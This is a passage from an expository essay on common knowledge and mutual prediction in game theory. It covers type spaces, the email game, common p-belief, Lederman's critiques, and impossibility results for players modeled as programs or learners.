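It remains to show that the circular definition picks out something definite. Let *E* be the event that Ann drank and *C* the set of states in which this is common knowledge. The definition then becomes an equation:

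*C* = the states in which everyone knows that both *E* and *C* hold

So *C* is a fixed point. For the cup, {a} solves the equation, but so does the empty set, because a fact that is never common knowledge is never known to be common knowledge. *C* is therefore defined as the largest solution. One always exists, because enlarging the set on the right-hand side never shrinks the result. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from all four states, gives {a, b}, then {a}, then {a} again, so {a} is the largest solution for the cup.

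The toast also had more than one fixed point, but Ann cannot impose one on Bob the way the writer of a definition can stipulate the largest. With the two cups, even the guarantee fails, because the drinker becomes less willing to take the left cup as the poisoner becomes more likely to choose it.

In 1988, the logician Jon Barwise compared three views of common knowledge: the endless list, the circular definition, and a shared situation that includes people's awareness of being in it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested something like the third in 1977. In Harman's account, the waiter and the guest are in a setting where they have heard the apology and know that they are in that setting. Barwise turned this into a fixed-point equation and argued that the equation is more general than the list. He gave examples in which every line of the list holds but the equation fails.

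Later authors proved that the list and the equation are equivalent, provided that anyone who knows every line of an endless list also knows the list as a whole. This condition always holds in Aumann's model. For models where it doesn't, Heifetz showed in 1999 that the equation implies every line of the list, and also further lines that come after all the finite ones, but that no such list, however long, implies the equation. This result supports Barwise and makes the equation the safer definition.

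### Harsanyi's types

Ann's choice in the toast depends on whether she thinks Bob is at least 60% likely to drink, so describing only what she knows is too coarse. The economist John Harsanyi dealt with probabilistic beliefs like hers in a three-part paper of 1967–68 on games whose players are unsure of each other's payoffs or of what the others know. If Bob may have given up alcohol, Ann has to estimate the probability that he has, Bob has to guess her estimate, she has to guess his guess, and so on. Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations".

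He solved this by giving each player a *type*, a single label for everything the player privately knows or believes. Each type has just one set of probabilities, which covers the uncertain facts and the other players' types together. In *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, Pintér (2012) calls the replacement of belief hierarchies by types the "Harsányi program".

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy carries over to the toast. Bob has two types. Confident Bob is certain that Ann will drink, and doubtful Bob thinks it only 20% likely. Ann has one type, with these beliefs about him:

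| | Bob drinks | Bob abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident Bob** | 50% | 0% |
| **Doubtful Bob** | 40% | 10% |

Adding up the columns gives Ann's first-order belief. She thinks Bob is 90% likely to drink, so she drinks. Adding up the rows gives her beliefs about his beliefs. She thinks he is equally likely to be certain that she will drink or to put the chance at 20%. Since Ann has only one type, both of Bob's types know all of this about her, and she knows that they do. The table and two numbers for Bob are enough to work out their beliefs at any order.

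They also show that Ann doesn't fully trust Bob's judgment. Doubtful Bob should abstain, because 20% is below the 60% threshold, but Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that he is doubtful and drinks anyway.

### From lists of beliefs to types

Harsanyi started from types and derived the belief hierarchies from them, which left open whether every reasonable hierarchy corresponds to a type. Mertens and Zamir in 1985, and Brandenburger and Dekel in 1993, built the hierarchies first.

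Let *S* be the set of possible facts, and write Δ(*S*) for the set of all ways to spread probability over *S*. With two people, each person's beliefs build up as follows:

1. A first-order belief is about the facts, so it is a member of Δ(*S*).
2. A second-order belief is about the facts and the other person's first-order belief, so it is a member of Δ(*S* × Δ(*S*)).
3. A third-order belief is about the facts, the other person's first-order belief and the other person's second-order belief.

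In general, let *X*₀ = *S* and *X*ₖ = *X*ₖ₋₁ × Δ(*X*ₖ₋₁). A belief of order *k* is a member of Δ(*X*ₖ₋₁). These sets get complicated quickly, even if *S* contains only two facts. In that case, Δ(*S*) contains a point for every number from 0 to 1, and second-order beliefs assign probabilities across those points.

Recording Ann's beliefs about the facts separately from her beliefs about Bob's beliefs would lose information. To judge whether Bob is rational, Ann has to match his actions with his beliefs. In the toast example, "90% likely to drink" and "50% likely to be confident" don't determine how likely Bob is to act against his own interest. Under the table above, the chance is 40%. If we move the 10% probability of abstaining from doubtful Bob to confident Bob, and adjust the other entries to keep the totals, the chance becomes 60%.

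The levels overlap, so they could contradict each other. A hierarchy is *coherent* if each belief agrees with the one below it on everything both cover. If Ann's second-order belief assigns a 90% probability to Bob drinking, her first-order belief must assign the same probability.

Coherence makes it possible to combine all the levels into one probability distribution over the facts and the other person's entire hierarchy. Ann must also be certain that Bob's hierarchy is coherent, that he is certain hers is, and so on. If *T* is the set of hierarchies that meet these requirements, the result is

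*T* ≅ Δ(*S* × *T*)

where ≅ means that the members of the two sides match up one to one. A type therefore amounts to a belief about the world and the other person's type. *T* appears on both sides, as *x* did in the pouring game's *x* = 2 + *x*/2, and again the solution replaces an endless process.

Unlike the solution to the pouring game, this one doesn't determine what anyone should do. One type of Ann is certain at every order that both will drink, another is equally certain that both will abstain, and the choice between drinking and abstaining remains open.

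### What the players must understand about the model

Brandenburger and Friedenberg wrote in 2010 that when a model uses a small set of types, it must be "transparent" to the players that the beliefs in the model, and only those, are possible. The toast example gives Ann a single type, so Bob can't doubt what she believes. Aumann recognized that his partitions require the same assumption. The four states of the cup leave out the possibility that Bob watched in hiding while Ann spotted him in a mirror. A modeller can add that state, but then has to assume that the enlarged model is itself common knowledge among the players.

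The usual reply is the *universal type space*, the set *T* above, which every smaller type space fits inside. If the players understand only that the true types are somewhere in *T*, they have ruled out no coherent hierarchy of the required kind, so the assumption looks harmless. This is a good defence of types as a general language for beliefs. It is a weaker defence of modelling a toast or an auction with two or three types, because the modeller still has to explain why the players would dismiss all the others.

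Mertens and Zamir's proof that a universal type space exists relies on *topology*, which here means a notion of which facts or beliefs are close to each other. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved that a universal type space exists without topology, using only what is needed to assign probabilities to events. But they had shown in 1996 that, without topology, some coherent hierarchies describe no type. Each level fits the one below, yet no single belief about the world and the other person's type produces the whole list. So the universal space need not contain every coherent hierarchy, and the claim that it includes them all depends on topology.

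The reply fails more badly for knowledge, because no universal space exists. For example, suppose Ann wonders how many orders of mutual knowledge Bob and Carol have of some fact. For every number *n*, she thinks it possible that they have exactly *n*. She may also think it possible that they have common knowledge, or she may have ruled that out. The model can be set up so that no statement of finite order distinguishes these two cases, because common knowledge matches a large enough *n* up to any given finite order.

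The difficulty disappears with probabilities, because the chance that Bob and Carol have every order is the limit of the chance that they have at least *n*. Settling the question for knowledge requires another level above all the finite ones, but that level leaves similar questions open, and the process never ends. Heifetz and Samet titled a separate 1998 paper *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the result depends partly on the language used to describe what people know. Brandenburger and Keisler later found a paradox that rules out a related kind of completeness even for quite simple descriptions of belief.

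## 1984 to 2018: whether a long finite chain can replace an infinite one

A type specifies a person's beliefs at every order, but in practice people can check only the first few. In some games, those few orders nearly determine what people do, so the rest hardly matter. In others, people can know a fact to the hundredth order and still act as they would if they had never learned it.

### What each level of rationality rules out

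In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced rationalizable actions, the ones that everyone's rationality alone can't rule out. They find these actions by eliminating the others. In the pouring game, for example, glasses hold at most 10 cl, and Ann's best pour is 2 cl plus half of what she expects Bob to pour.

1. Ann is rational. She expects Bob to pour something between 0 and 10 cl, so she pours between 2 and 7 cl.
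2. Ann also knows that Bob is rational. By the first step he pours between 2 and 7 cl, so she pours between 3 and 5.5 cl.
3. Ann also knows that Bob knows that she is rational. By the second step he pours between 3 and 5.5 cl, so she pours between 3.5 and 4.75 cl.

Each level halves the range, and after ten levels it is less than 0.01 cl wide. Only 4 cl survives every level, so it is the only rationalizable pour. Unrolling also gave 4 cl, but it needed a starting guess, and elimination doesn't.

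Elimination removes no actions in the toast example. Each action is a best response to some expectation, so Ann learns nothing about what Bob will do from knowing that he is rational, at any level of reasoning. Both choices also survive for both players in the two-cups example.

Rationalizability assumes *common belief in rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is, and so on without end. If there are finitely many actions, a finite part of this list is enough, because the elimination has to stop, as the calculation with Aumann's partitions did. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues in his Oxford thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, that theorists use the infinite list here for convenience, because it lets one theorem cover every finite game, however many rounds of elimination each game takes.

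Doubts about a single player can stop the elimination early. Shi and Naumov (2024), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, work through a guessing game that resembles Keynes's newspaper contest. Two adults and a child each name a whole number from 1 to 10, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Here is the highest number that an adult can still reasonably name after each level:

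| Level | Common belief that all three are rational | Adults think the child may name anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, the adults still believe in each other's rationality at every order, but they won't go below 5 because the child might name 10. If the child is a prodigy and notices that they underrate her, she can work out that neither adult will go above 5, so she should name 3 or less.

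### Two generals and a messenger

In the 1970s computer scientists came up with a problem about messages that may not arrive. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but attacking alone would be catastrophic. Their generals, North and South, can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, where he may be captured. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed this *coordinated attack problem* in terms of common knowledge in a paper whose journal version appeared in 1990.

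North sends word that he will attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, South knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows. South can send the messenger back to confirm, but then South doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds one order of knowledge, and whoever sent the last message never knows whether it arrived.

Suppose the generals had a plan that made both of them attack after a certain number of deliveries and never let one attack alone. The sender of the last message sees the same thing whether or not it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must therefore attack even if the message is lost, which means the plan works without that message. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without exchanging any messages. If they wouldn't do that, no plan can guarantee a joint attack.

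Halpern and Moses showed that uncertain timing causes the same trouble, even if every message arrives. Say a message takes either no time or one second, and nobody can tell which. North can't be sure that South has it until a second after sending it. South may have received it the moment North sent it, so South can't be sure that North is sure until a second after receiving it. But South may also have received it a second after North sent it, so North can't be sure that South is sure of this until two seconds after sending it, and so on. The list gets longer every second and is never complete. But if the generals have accurate watches and the message states when North sent it, every line of the list is true one second after that time.

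These results are about guarantees, and the researcher Abram Demski objects that a sensible general would weigh the risks instead. If the enemy catches one messenger in a hundred, North can send his message and attack at dawn, and South can attack if the message arrives. North then attacks alone 1% of the time. With the payoffs from the toast example, 2 for acting together and −3 for acting alone, he averages 1.95. This is a good answer for a general, but it doesn't help an engineer whose system must never complete only half of a transaction.

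### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) described a case in which weighing the risks doesn't help. In the toast version, the wine is good or bad with equal probability. If it is good, the payoffs are the usual ones. If it is bad, anyone who drinks it loses 3, whatever the other person does. Only Ann finds out which it is. If the wine is good, her phone automatically sends Bob a message. His phone automatically confirms it, her phone confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 0.01 probability of going missing. Ann and Bob then see how many messages their own phones sent, and decide whether to drink.

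The phones send 100 messages on average before one goes missing. Ann and Bob therefore usually know that the wine is good, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still abstain.

If Ann's phone sent nothing, the wine is bad and she abstains. If Bob's phone sent nothing, either the wine is bad (probability 0.5) or it is good and Ann's first message went missing (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). So he thinks the wine is 99% likely to be bad, and he abstains.

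Now suppose Ann's phone sent one message and got no reply. Either her message was lost, which had probability 0.01, or it arrived and Bob's reply was lost, which had probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at 0.01/0.0199, or about 50.3%. If her message was lost, Bob received nothing and abstains. So even if Bob would certainly drink after receiving her message, Ann can put the probability that he drinks at no more than 49.7%. She needs 60%, so she abstains too.

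The rest follows the same pattern:

| Messages sent by own phone | More likely explanation (50.3%) | What the other then does | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: 1 | his message went missing, so Ann's phone sent 1 | abstains | abstain |
| Ann: 2 | her second went missing, so Bob's phone sent 1 | abstains | abstain |
| Bob: 2 | his second went missing, so Ann's phone sent 2 | abstains | abstain |
| Ann: 3 | her third went missing, so Bob's phone sent 2 | abstains | abstain |

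Each row relies on the one before it, and the table never ends. Abstaining is the only rationalizable choice at every count, even after a million messages. Rubinstein's own game differs slightly, and his result for it is slightly weaker. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the two situations have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the argument starts the same way.

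The confirmations cause the problem. If Ann's phone sent one message and Bob's never replied, Ann could drink whenever she knew that the wine was good, and Bob could drink whenever he had her message. Neither would have a reason to act differently, and they would drink together 99% of the time when the wine was good. Rubinstein noted that a known limit on the number of messages makes such an agreement possible. A less precise display would also work. Suppose the phones show "5 or more" instead of exact counts above 4. If Ann sees this, she can be 99% sure that Bob sees it too, and they can agree to drink in that case. They may still both abstain, as in the ordinary toast, but their reasoning no longer rules out drinking.

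Lederman's thesis lists other ways the game is unusual. One is that players lose more from failure than they gain from success. If they lost less than 1.98 by drinking alone, Ann's 49.7% would be enough, and both could drink as soon as each phone had sent a message. Someone who waits fifteen minutes for a friend who never turns up usually loses less than the meeting was worth. The phones also send messages automatically, and players lose nothing by reading them. In 2001, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson studied a version in which people choose whether to send messages and lose a little by attending to them. If these losses are small enough, acting together after a few messages is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that a few people who behaved differently would do worse. Ignoring all messages is not stable in this sense.

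But *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, reports that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once. It may even hold when players can decide whether to communicate.

### Confidence instead of certainty

Also in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed another way to measure closeness to common knowledge. They relaxed Aumann's idea of a self-evident event by requiring only that everyone think the event at least *p* likely whenever it happens, where *p* is a number such as 0.9. A fact is *common p-belief* if such an event has happened and everyone thinks the fact at least *p* likely whenever that event happens. They showed that if a game's payoffs are common *p*-belief and *p* is close enough to 1, people can do nearly what they would do under common knowledge, and nobody would gain much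 by deviating.

For the toast, *p* has to be at least 0.6. Suppose again that Ann's phone sends a single message. Whenever the wine is good and the message arrives, Ann thinks it 99% likely that both are true, and Bob is certain of it. So it is common 0.99-belief that the wine is good, which is enough for them to drink.

With endless confirmations, no such event exists. One candidate is the event that the phones sent at least ten messages between them. If they sent exactly ten, Ann's phone sent five, and she can't tell this from the case in which her fifth message went missing and the total was nine. She thinks nine is slightly more likely, so she gives the event a probability of only 49.7%. The same problem arises with a minimum of eleven messages or a thousand, because someone is in Ann's position whenever the total is exactly the minimum. So for any *p* above 0.497, it is never common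 *p*-belief that the wine is good, and Ann and Bob need 0.6.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a waiter tastes the wine and, if it is good, texts Ann and Bob separately, and each text has a 1% chance of going missing. If Ann gets her text, she knows the wine is good and thinks it 99% likely that Bob knows too, but she doesn't *know* that he knows, so they lack even the second order of knowledge. Yet they can agree to drink if they get a text, and with these payoffs the agreement would hold even if 40% of texts went missing. In the email game, they have 99 orders of knowledge after 99 successful deliveries and still can't agree to drink. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of how close people are to common knowledge.

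Common *p*-belief, which is defined in terms of an event, differs slightly from a list on which everyone thinks the fact *p* likely, everyone thinks it *p* likely that everyone does, and so on. Lederman notes in his survey article *Common Knowledge* (2017) that the two definitions agree when *p* is 1 and can differ when it is lower. The event-based definition is the one that works in the toast, because it describes the circumstances in which both people drink.

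### A doubt far up the chain

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that the email game is one case of a much more general phenomenon. If Ann and Bob have common knowledge that the wine is good, both drinking and abstaining are rationalizable. The email game produces people whose beliefs about the wine match Ann and Bob's up to any finite order you choose, but for whom only abstaining is rationalizable. Their reason for abstaining goes back to the case where the wine is bad, in which abstaining is best whatever the other person does. Nobody believes the wine is bad, but they can't rule out that somebody thinks that somebody thinks, and so on, that it is.

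The same method can make people drink if the possible bad wine is replaced with a possible wine so good that anyone would drink it alone. Given suitable beliefs about who has heard of this wine, Ann and Bob can be certain to a very high order that their wine is ordinary and still have drinking as their only rationalizable choice.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this holds for every rationalizable action in every finite game, as long as each action has some possible payoffs that would make it best whatever the others do. For any beliefs and any action rationalizable under them, there are other beliefs that are almost the same up to any chosen order and make that action the only rationalizable one. So a researcher who measured Ann's beliefs to the fiftieth order could not use them to rule out either choice. A theory in which sensible people always choose the better equilibrium has to assume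 something about orders of belief too high for anyone to measure.

The theorem shows that such beliefs exist but gives no reason to think that people often have them. It also doesn't affect the pouring game, because only one pour is rationalizable there. In another 2007 paper, Weinstein and Yildiz gave a condition under which the effect of beliefs beyond order *k* shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. In the pouring game, a simple example, the players' preferences give each order half the effect of the one before, so a short chain leads to almost the same pour as an infinite one. Ann's beliefs beyond the tenth order change her pour by less than 0.01 cl.

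### Whether anyone needs common knowledge

*Reasoning about Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Halpern, Moses and two colleagues, describes common knowledge as "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". Lederman disagrees in his thesis, where he imagines that an angel visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. A general needs only to believe that the other will attack, so both now have every reason to attack, although neither knows what the other has heard.

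This leaves open where the belief comes from if there are no angels. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) challenges the proof that generals who attack must have common belief that they will. The proof assumes that a general attacks only if he believes the other will, that a general who attacks believes he is attacking, and that the generals have common belief in both of these facts. If they both attack, then each believes that both are attacking. Because each believes that the first two assumptions also hold for the other, each believes that the other believes that both are attacking, and so on. Lederman keeps the first two assumptions but drops the common belief in them. Each general might think that the other may be a fanatic who attacks regardless, or that the other may take *him* for one. The proof then fails, even if the generals are rational and believe so to any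 finite order.

The same repair works for the email game. Suppose Ann is rational, but Bob thinks there is a 21% chance that she is impulsive and drinks whenever she knows that the wine is good. Suppose also that a rational Ann drinks once she has received a confirmation. If Bob's phone has sent one message, he thinks there is a 49.7% chance that his confirmation arrived, in which case Ann drinks whichever type she is. If it didn't arrive, there is still a 21% chance that she drinks. The total is 49.7% + 0.21 × 50.3%, or about 60.3%, so Bob drinks. Ann can work this out, so once she has his confirmation she is sure that he will drink. She then drinks too, which means they need two deliveries instead of infinitely many.

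Bob's doubt has to be substantial. If he thought Ann only 5% likely to be impulsive, he would abstain, and the original argument would apply again. But Lederman shows that the doubt can be at any order. Bob could be sure that Ann is rational and still wonder whether she is sure that he is. Such doubt seems plausible among people who have never met. It also fits the experiments Lederman cites, in which people playing games closely related to the email game often take the risk after a few messages. Lederman adds in his survey that common *p*-belief in rationality, for suitable *p*, can also let people coordinate after finitely many messages.

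Defenders of common knowledge can point to a different sort of case, which the survey takes from the philosopher Daniel Greco. A professor asks her students to write down a US state without conferring. If they all write the same one, and it isn't the state they are in, each wins $10. If she tells the class that she grew up in Maine, Maine becomes the obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student and says she is telling nobody else, every student knows about Maine, but it is no longer an obvious answer. She could also whisper to each student that she has told everybody, but that the others all think they are the only ones who know. This still seems very different from an announcement, and she can add further layers without end.

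The whispers get harder to follow, and a student who doubts that the others have followed them has a good reason not to write "Maine", so the example may not be evidence that no finite order is enough. Lederman also describes students who can take in an infinite list of such whispers in a second or so. They might then have common knowledge of where she grew up, but it still wouldn't seem public in the way an announcement is. If that is right, the infinite list doesn't explain what makes the announcement special.

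His most ambitious argument is that people lack common knowledge even of what is in plain view. In the thesis, two contestants on a game show look at a sapling 70 inches tall. If it is taller than 6 inches and both press a hidden button, they receive $1,000,000. If it isn't, or if only one of them presses, whoever pressed pays $10,000. Each can judge the sapling's height to within 6 inches, and the other's estimate of it to within 1 inch. Ann estimates 70 inches, so she knows that it is at least 64. Bob may have estimated 69, so she can be sure only that he knows it is at least 63. If he did estimate 69, for all he knows she estimated 68 and knows only that it is at least 62. Each further order lowers the minimum by an inch, so at the 59th order they can't exclude a height of 6 inches, yet anyone would press the button.

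Lederman later published the argument in an article also called *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), using a sailboat instead of the sapling. In it, he writes that for their minds to be completely open to each other, people would have to "access others' minds as if they were their own".

To stop the slide, the margin of error has to vanish at some particular height, so a critic could not just say that Ann sometimes knows that the sapling can't look an inch shorter to Bob. If the margin vanished at 7 inches, people would have to be perfectly accurate about saplings just above that height, which nobody is. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the endless list fails in the sailboat case but argue that the facts are still public in Lewis's sense. Lewis asked what a scene gives people reason to believe, so his account does not depend on what they actually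 know at the 59th order. This seems to explain well why the sailboat feels public, but it leaves open what people need to coordinate successfully.

Common *p*-belief helps with that question. When both contestants estimate more than 36 inches, it is roughly common 0.5-belief that the sapling is tall enough. This is because someone whose estimate is just above 36 thinks it about 50% likely that the other's is too, provided that errors in either direction are equally likely. With a million dollars to win and ten thousand to lose, pressing is worthwhile even if the other person is only 1% likely to press, so 50% is easily enough. If the contestants had to be 60% sure, as in the toast, the event that both estimates exceed 36 inches wouldn't be enough.

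Demski has a shorter argument that nobody ever has common knowledge. People who have it also know that they have it, so the slightest doubt rules it out, and there is always some doubt. For example, Bob may have blinked when Ann drank from the cup. How convincing this is depends on what "know" means. Game theorists usually take it to mean probability 1, which makes the argument hard to reject. In ordinary speech, people know where they parked the car even though someone could have stolen it. If knowledge is compatible with doubts like that, common knowledge may be too, and the sapling example is the stronger objection to it. Demski suggests replacing common knowledge with common *p*-belief, though he is unsure whether that captures everything people mean by the term.

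The philosopher Timothy Williamson has called common knowledge a convenient idealization, like a frictionless plane. A real table behaves more like a frictionless one the more you polish it. The comparison holds if polishing means making the waiter's texts more reliable, but not if it means adding confirmations, which bring Ann and Bob no closer to drinking. If they have agreed to drink whenever they get a text from the waiter, they drink good wine together 81% of the time when nine texts in ten arrive and 98% of the time when 99 in a hundred do.

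## 1987 to 2006: proofs that mutual prediction must fail somewhere

So far, Ann and Bob have drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, however long the reasoning. In the 1980s some game theorists began to ask how players would reach these conclusions. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, remarked that he could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which moves reveal information, each supported by serious arguments. To address this, he modeled the players as computing machines. Such a machine must compute an action from its input in definite steps, and on some inputs it may run forever.

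### Players who can read each other's programs

In this approach, each player is a program that receives the text of the other player's program and returns an action. Binmore pictured players with a full description of themselves written on their foreheads. People never know this much about each other, but the assumption rules out missing information as the reason if Ann still can't predict Bob.

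A model cannot include a player for every rule that picks an action against each kind of player, because there are always more rules than kinds. With three kinds of player and two actions, there are 2³ = 8 rules. If each rule counts as a kind of player, there are eight kinds, and so 2⁸ = 256 rules. The rules outnumber the kinds even if there are infinitely many kinds. Programs avoid this problem because each one is a finite text that any other program can read.

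Anderlini (1990) also studied such players in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*. Church's thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, a simple idealized computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any procedure that follows definite rules. If the thesis is right, the limits on programs apply to every player who reasons by such rules.

Now let Ann be the drinker in the two-cup game and Bob the poisoner. Suppose that someone has written a perfect program for Ann. Whatever program Bob uses, hers returns a cup, and never the one he poisons. Bob can then use this program:

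```
bob(ann's text):
    run ann on bob's own text
    return the cup that ann picks
```

By assumption `ann` always returns a cup, so `bob` returns the same cup, and Ann drinks the poison. The perfect program therefore can't exist. Against this opponent, any program for Ann either picks the wrong cup or never returns one. If `ann` runs `bob` to find out what it does, `bob` starts by running `ann`, which leads to the same endless calls as in the toast.

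One step looks suspicious, because `bob` needs its own text, and no text can contain a complete copy of itself with something added. But a program can rebuild its text from a shorter piece, as these two lines of the language Python do:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, and the second inserts the template into itself and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines. A longer program can use the same trick to obtain its own text.

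Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Alan Turing used one in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

### What happens if a program never finishes

An ordinary game has no rule for a player who never chooses, so suppose each player has a default action that takes effect if their program returns nothing. If Ann's default is the right cup and Bob's is to poison the left, Ann has a perfect program after all. It runs `bob` on the text of `ann` and takes the cup that `bob` doesn't poison. If `bob` runs forever, so does `ann`, and the defaults keep her safe. But if both defaults are the left cup, Bob's program above poisons her every time.

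In the toast, both players can have a perfect program if both defaults are to abstain. Each program runs the other and copies its choice. The two programs then run forever, so the defaults apply and both players abstain. This works in any two-player game where the defaults are best responses to each other. If Ann's default is to drink and Bob's is to abstain, neither has a perfect program. The default determines the outcome here, as the starting guess did when Ann unrolled the calls, and both come from outside the reasoning.

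Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, excluded the troublesome opponents instead. He assumed that the players' programs are common knowledge, that the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games, and that the opponent's program is itself rational. Under these assumptions, a program can always choose rationally, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Other combinations of games and opponents also work, but no single program is rational on all of them. Ann still has a smaller version of her old problem, because she has to know which combination Bob wrote his program for.

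### Opponents that a program can predict

Ann can still predict many particular opponents. If Bob's program has to finish within a million steps and Ann has somewhat more time, she can run it to the end and see what it does. The program that defeats her can't meet that limit, because it has to run hers from start to finish, which takes more than a million steps. Only one of the two players can have this advantage over the other, as the schoolboy in Poe's story had over his opponents.

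The diagonal argument also needs a choice that jumps from one cup to the other. Even if Bob is as contrary as he can be and pours 10 cl minus whatever Ann predicts, a prediction of 5 cl is correct. Probabilities can also allow a correct prediction with the cups, as they did in Nash's equilibrium. If Bob tosses a coin whenever Ann puts the chance of poison in the left cup at exactly 50%, that prediction is correct.

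It also matters whether a prediction must be right only about what the other person actually does, or would have to stay right whatever they did. Dekel and Gul make this point in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, using Newcomb's puzzle. Box A always holds $1,000. A genie puts a million dollars in box B if he foresees that a person will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Dekel and Gul would take both boxes, so a good genie foresees this and leaves B empty. If they took only B after all, he would be wrong. They argue that a genie who is right even about people who depart from what he foresaw leads to a contradiction. Nash equilibrium only needs predictions to be right about what actually happens, so the diagonal argument doesn't threaten Nash's theorem.

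### Learning to predict

Players who can't read each other's programs may still learn from experience. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied people who play the same game with each other forever. Each knows their own payoffs and has beliefs about the other's *plan*, a rule that gives an action after every possible history of play. The players update these beliefs by the laws of probability and always follow a plan that is best given what they believe. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's beliefs give the other's actual plan a probability above zero, a condition they called a *grain of truth*, the players come to predict each other's behaviour, and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

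Even a small initial probability on Bob's actual plan limits how often he can surprise Ann. Suppose the plan involves no chance and Ann starts by giving it a probability of 1%. The probability that her beliefs assign to everything he has done so far can never fall below 1%, because his plan would produce all of it. Whenever he does something that she thought at most 50% likely, that probability at least halves. Seven halvings would bring it below 0.8%, so he can surprise her in this way at most six times, even if they play forever.

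Both players need a grain of truth at once, which is difficult because each is choosing a best response to beliefs about the other. But it is possible, for example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will cooperate until some round that she doesn't know, possibly forever, and then defect, and that he will defect forever once she has defected. After the first defection she should always defect too, so she only has to decide when to defect if he hasn't already. Her best plan is therefore the same kind she expects from him. If each player gives every plan of this kind a positive probability, both have a grain of truth.

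Such sets are rare. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe slow progress towards richer sets and several impossibility results.

### Why the best response tends to fall outside the set

Suppose Ann and Bob play the two-cup game every evening, with salt in place of poison. Ann thinks Bob has one of three plans: he always salts the left cup (50%), always salts the right (30%), or alternates, starting with the left (20%). On the first evening she puts the chance of salt in the left cup at 70%, so she picks the cup on the right.

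All her later choices follow from these numbers and what she sees. Bob could therefore have a fourth plan, to work out her choice each evening and salt that cup. On the first evening he salts the right cup, which leaves only "always right" on her list. On the second she expects salt in the right cup again, so she picks the left, which he has salted. She had thought it impossible that he would salt the right cup and then the left.

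Ann could add this fourth plan to her list, but that would change her calculation, and a different plan would then defeat her. A longer list doesn't help either. As long as she picks the cup she thinks less likely to contain salt, the plan that defeats her surprises her every evening. By the halving argument, any plan she gives a positive probability can surprise her only finitely many times, so she must give this one a probability of zero.

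In 1997, John Nachbar turned this conflict into a theorem about two players who know the payoffs of the game they are repeating. He asked whether their beliefs, together with a set of plans for each of them, could meet three conditions:

- Each player would learn to predict the other if both used any plans from these sets.
- The sets contain simple variations on the plans in them, and what is available to one player is also available, suitably relabelled, to the other.
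- Each player's set contains a plan that is best given that player's beliefs.

In many games, including matching pennies, no beliefs meet all three conditions. If Ann's best plan is in her set, the second condition means that Bob's set contains the plan that defeats it. The first condition then requires her to learn to predict that plan, but she can't.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because they require Ann's beliefs to cover only the plan that Bob actually uses. If Ann and Bob start out in equilibrium, each certain of the other's plan, their beliefs contain far more than a grain of truth, but they have nothing left to learn. Nachbar was challenging the hope that open-minded players would reach equilibrium without starting there, and his theorem is strong evidence against the simplest version of that hope.

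Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, show that the set of all plans a computer could follow has the same defect. Some of these plans have no best response that a computer could follow, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every plan that needs only a fixed amount of memory has a best response that also needs only a fixed amount, but finding it may take a more powerful machine.

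### Opponents with unknown payoffs

Nachbar's theorem leaves open that players might do nearly as well with a rough prediction. But in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (2001), Foster and Young show that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Ann has to act while she is still learning about Bob, and seeing what she does can change his next move.

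Unknown payoffs prevent the players from settling on randomizing, which was the solution for Holmes and Moriarty. Suppose, in a variation on the salted cups, that the cups contain different wines and each player has a private taste that makes success with one cup worth slightly more than success with the other. Ann has a reason to randomize only if her estimate of Bob's behaviour makes her exactly indifferent between the cups. The estimate that would do this depends on her taste, which could be anywhere in a continuous range, so she will practically never have that exact estimate. She therefore makes a definite choice every evening, and so does Bob. If both had nearly accurate predictions, each would be almost certain of the other's choice, and one of them would then want to switch cups.

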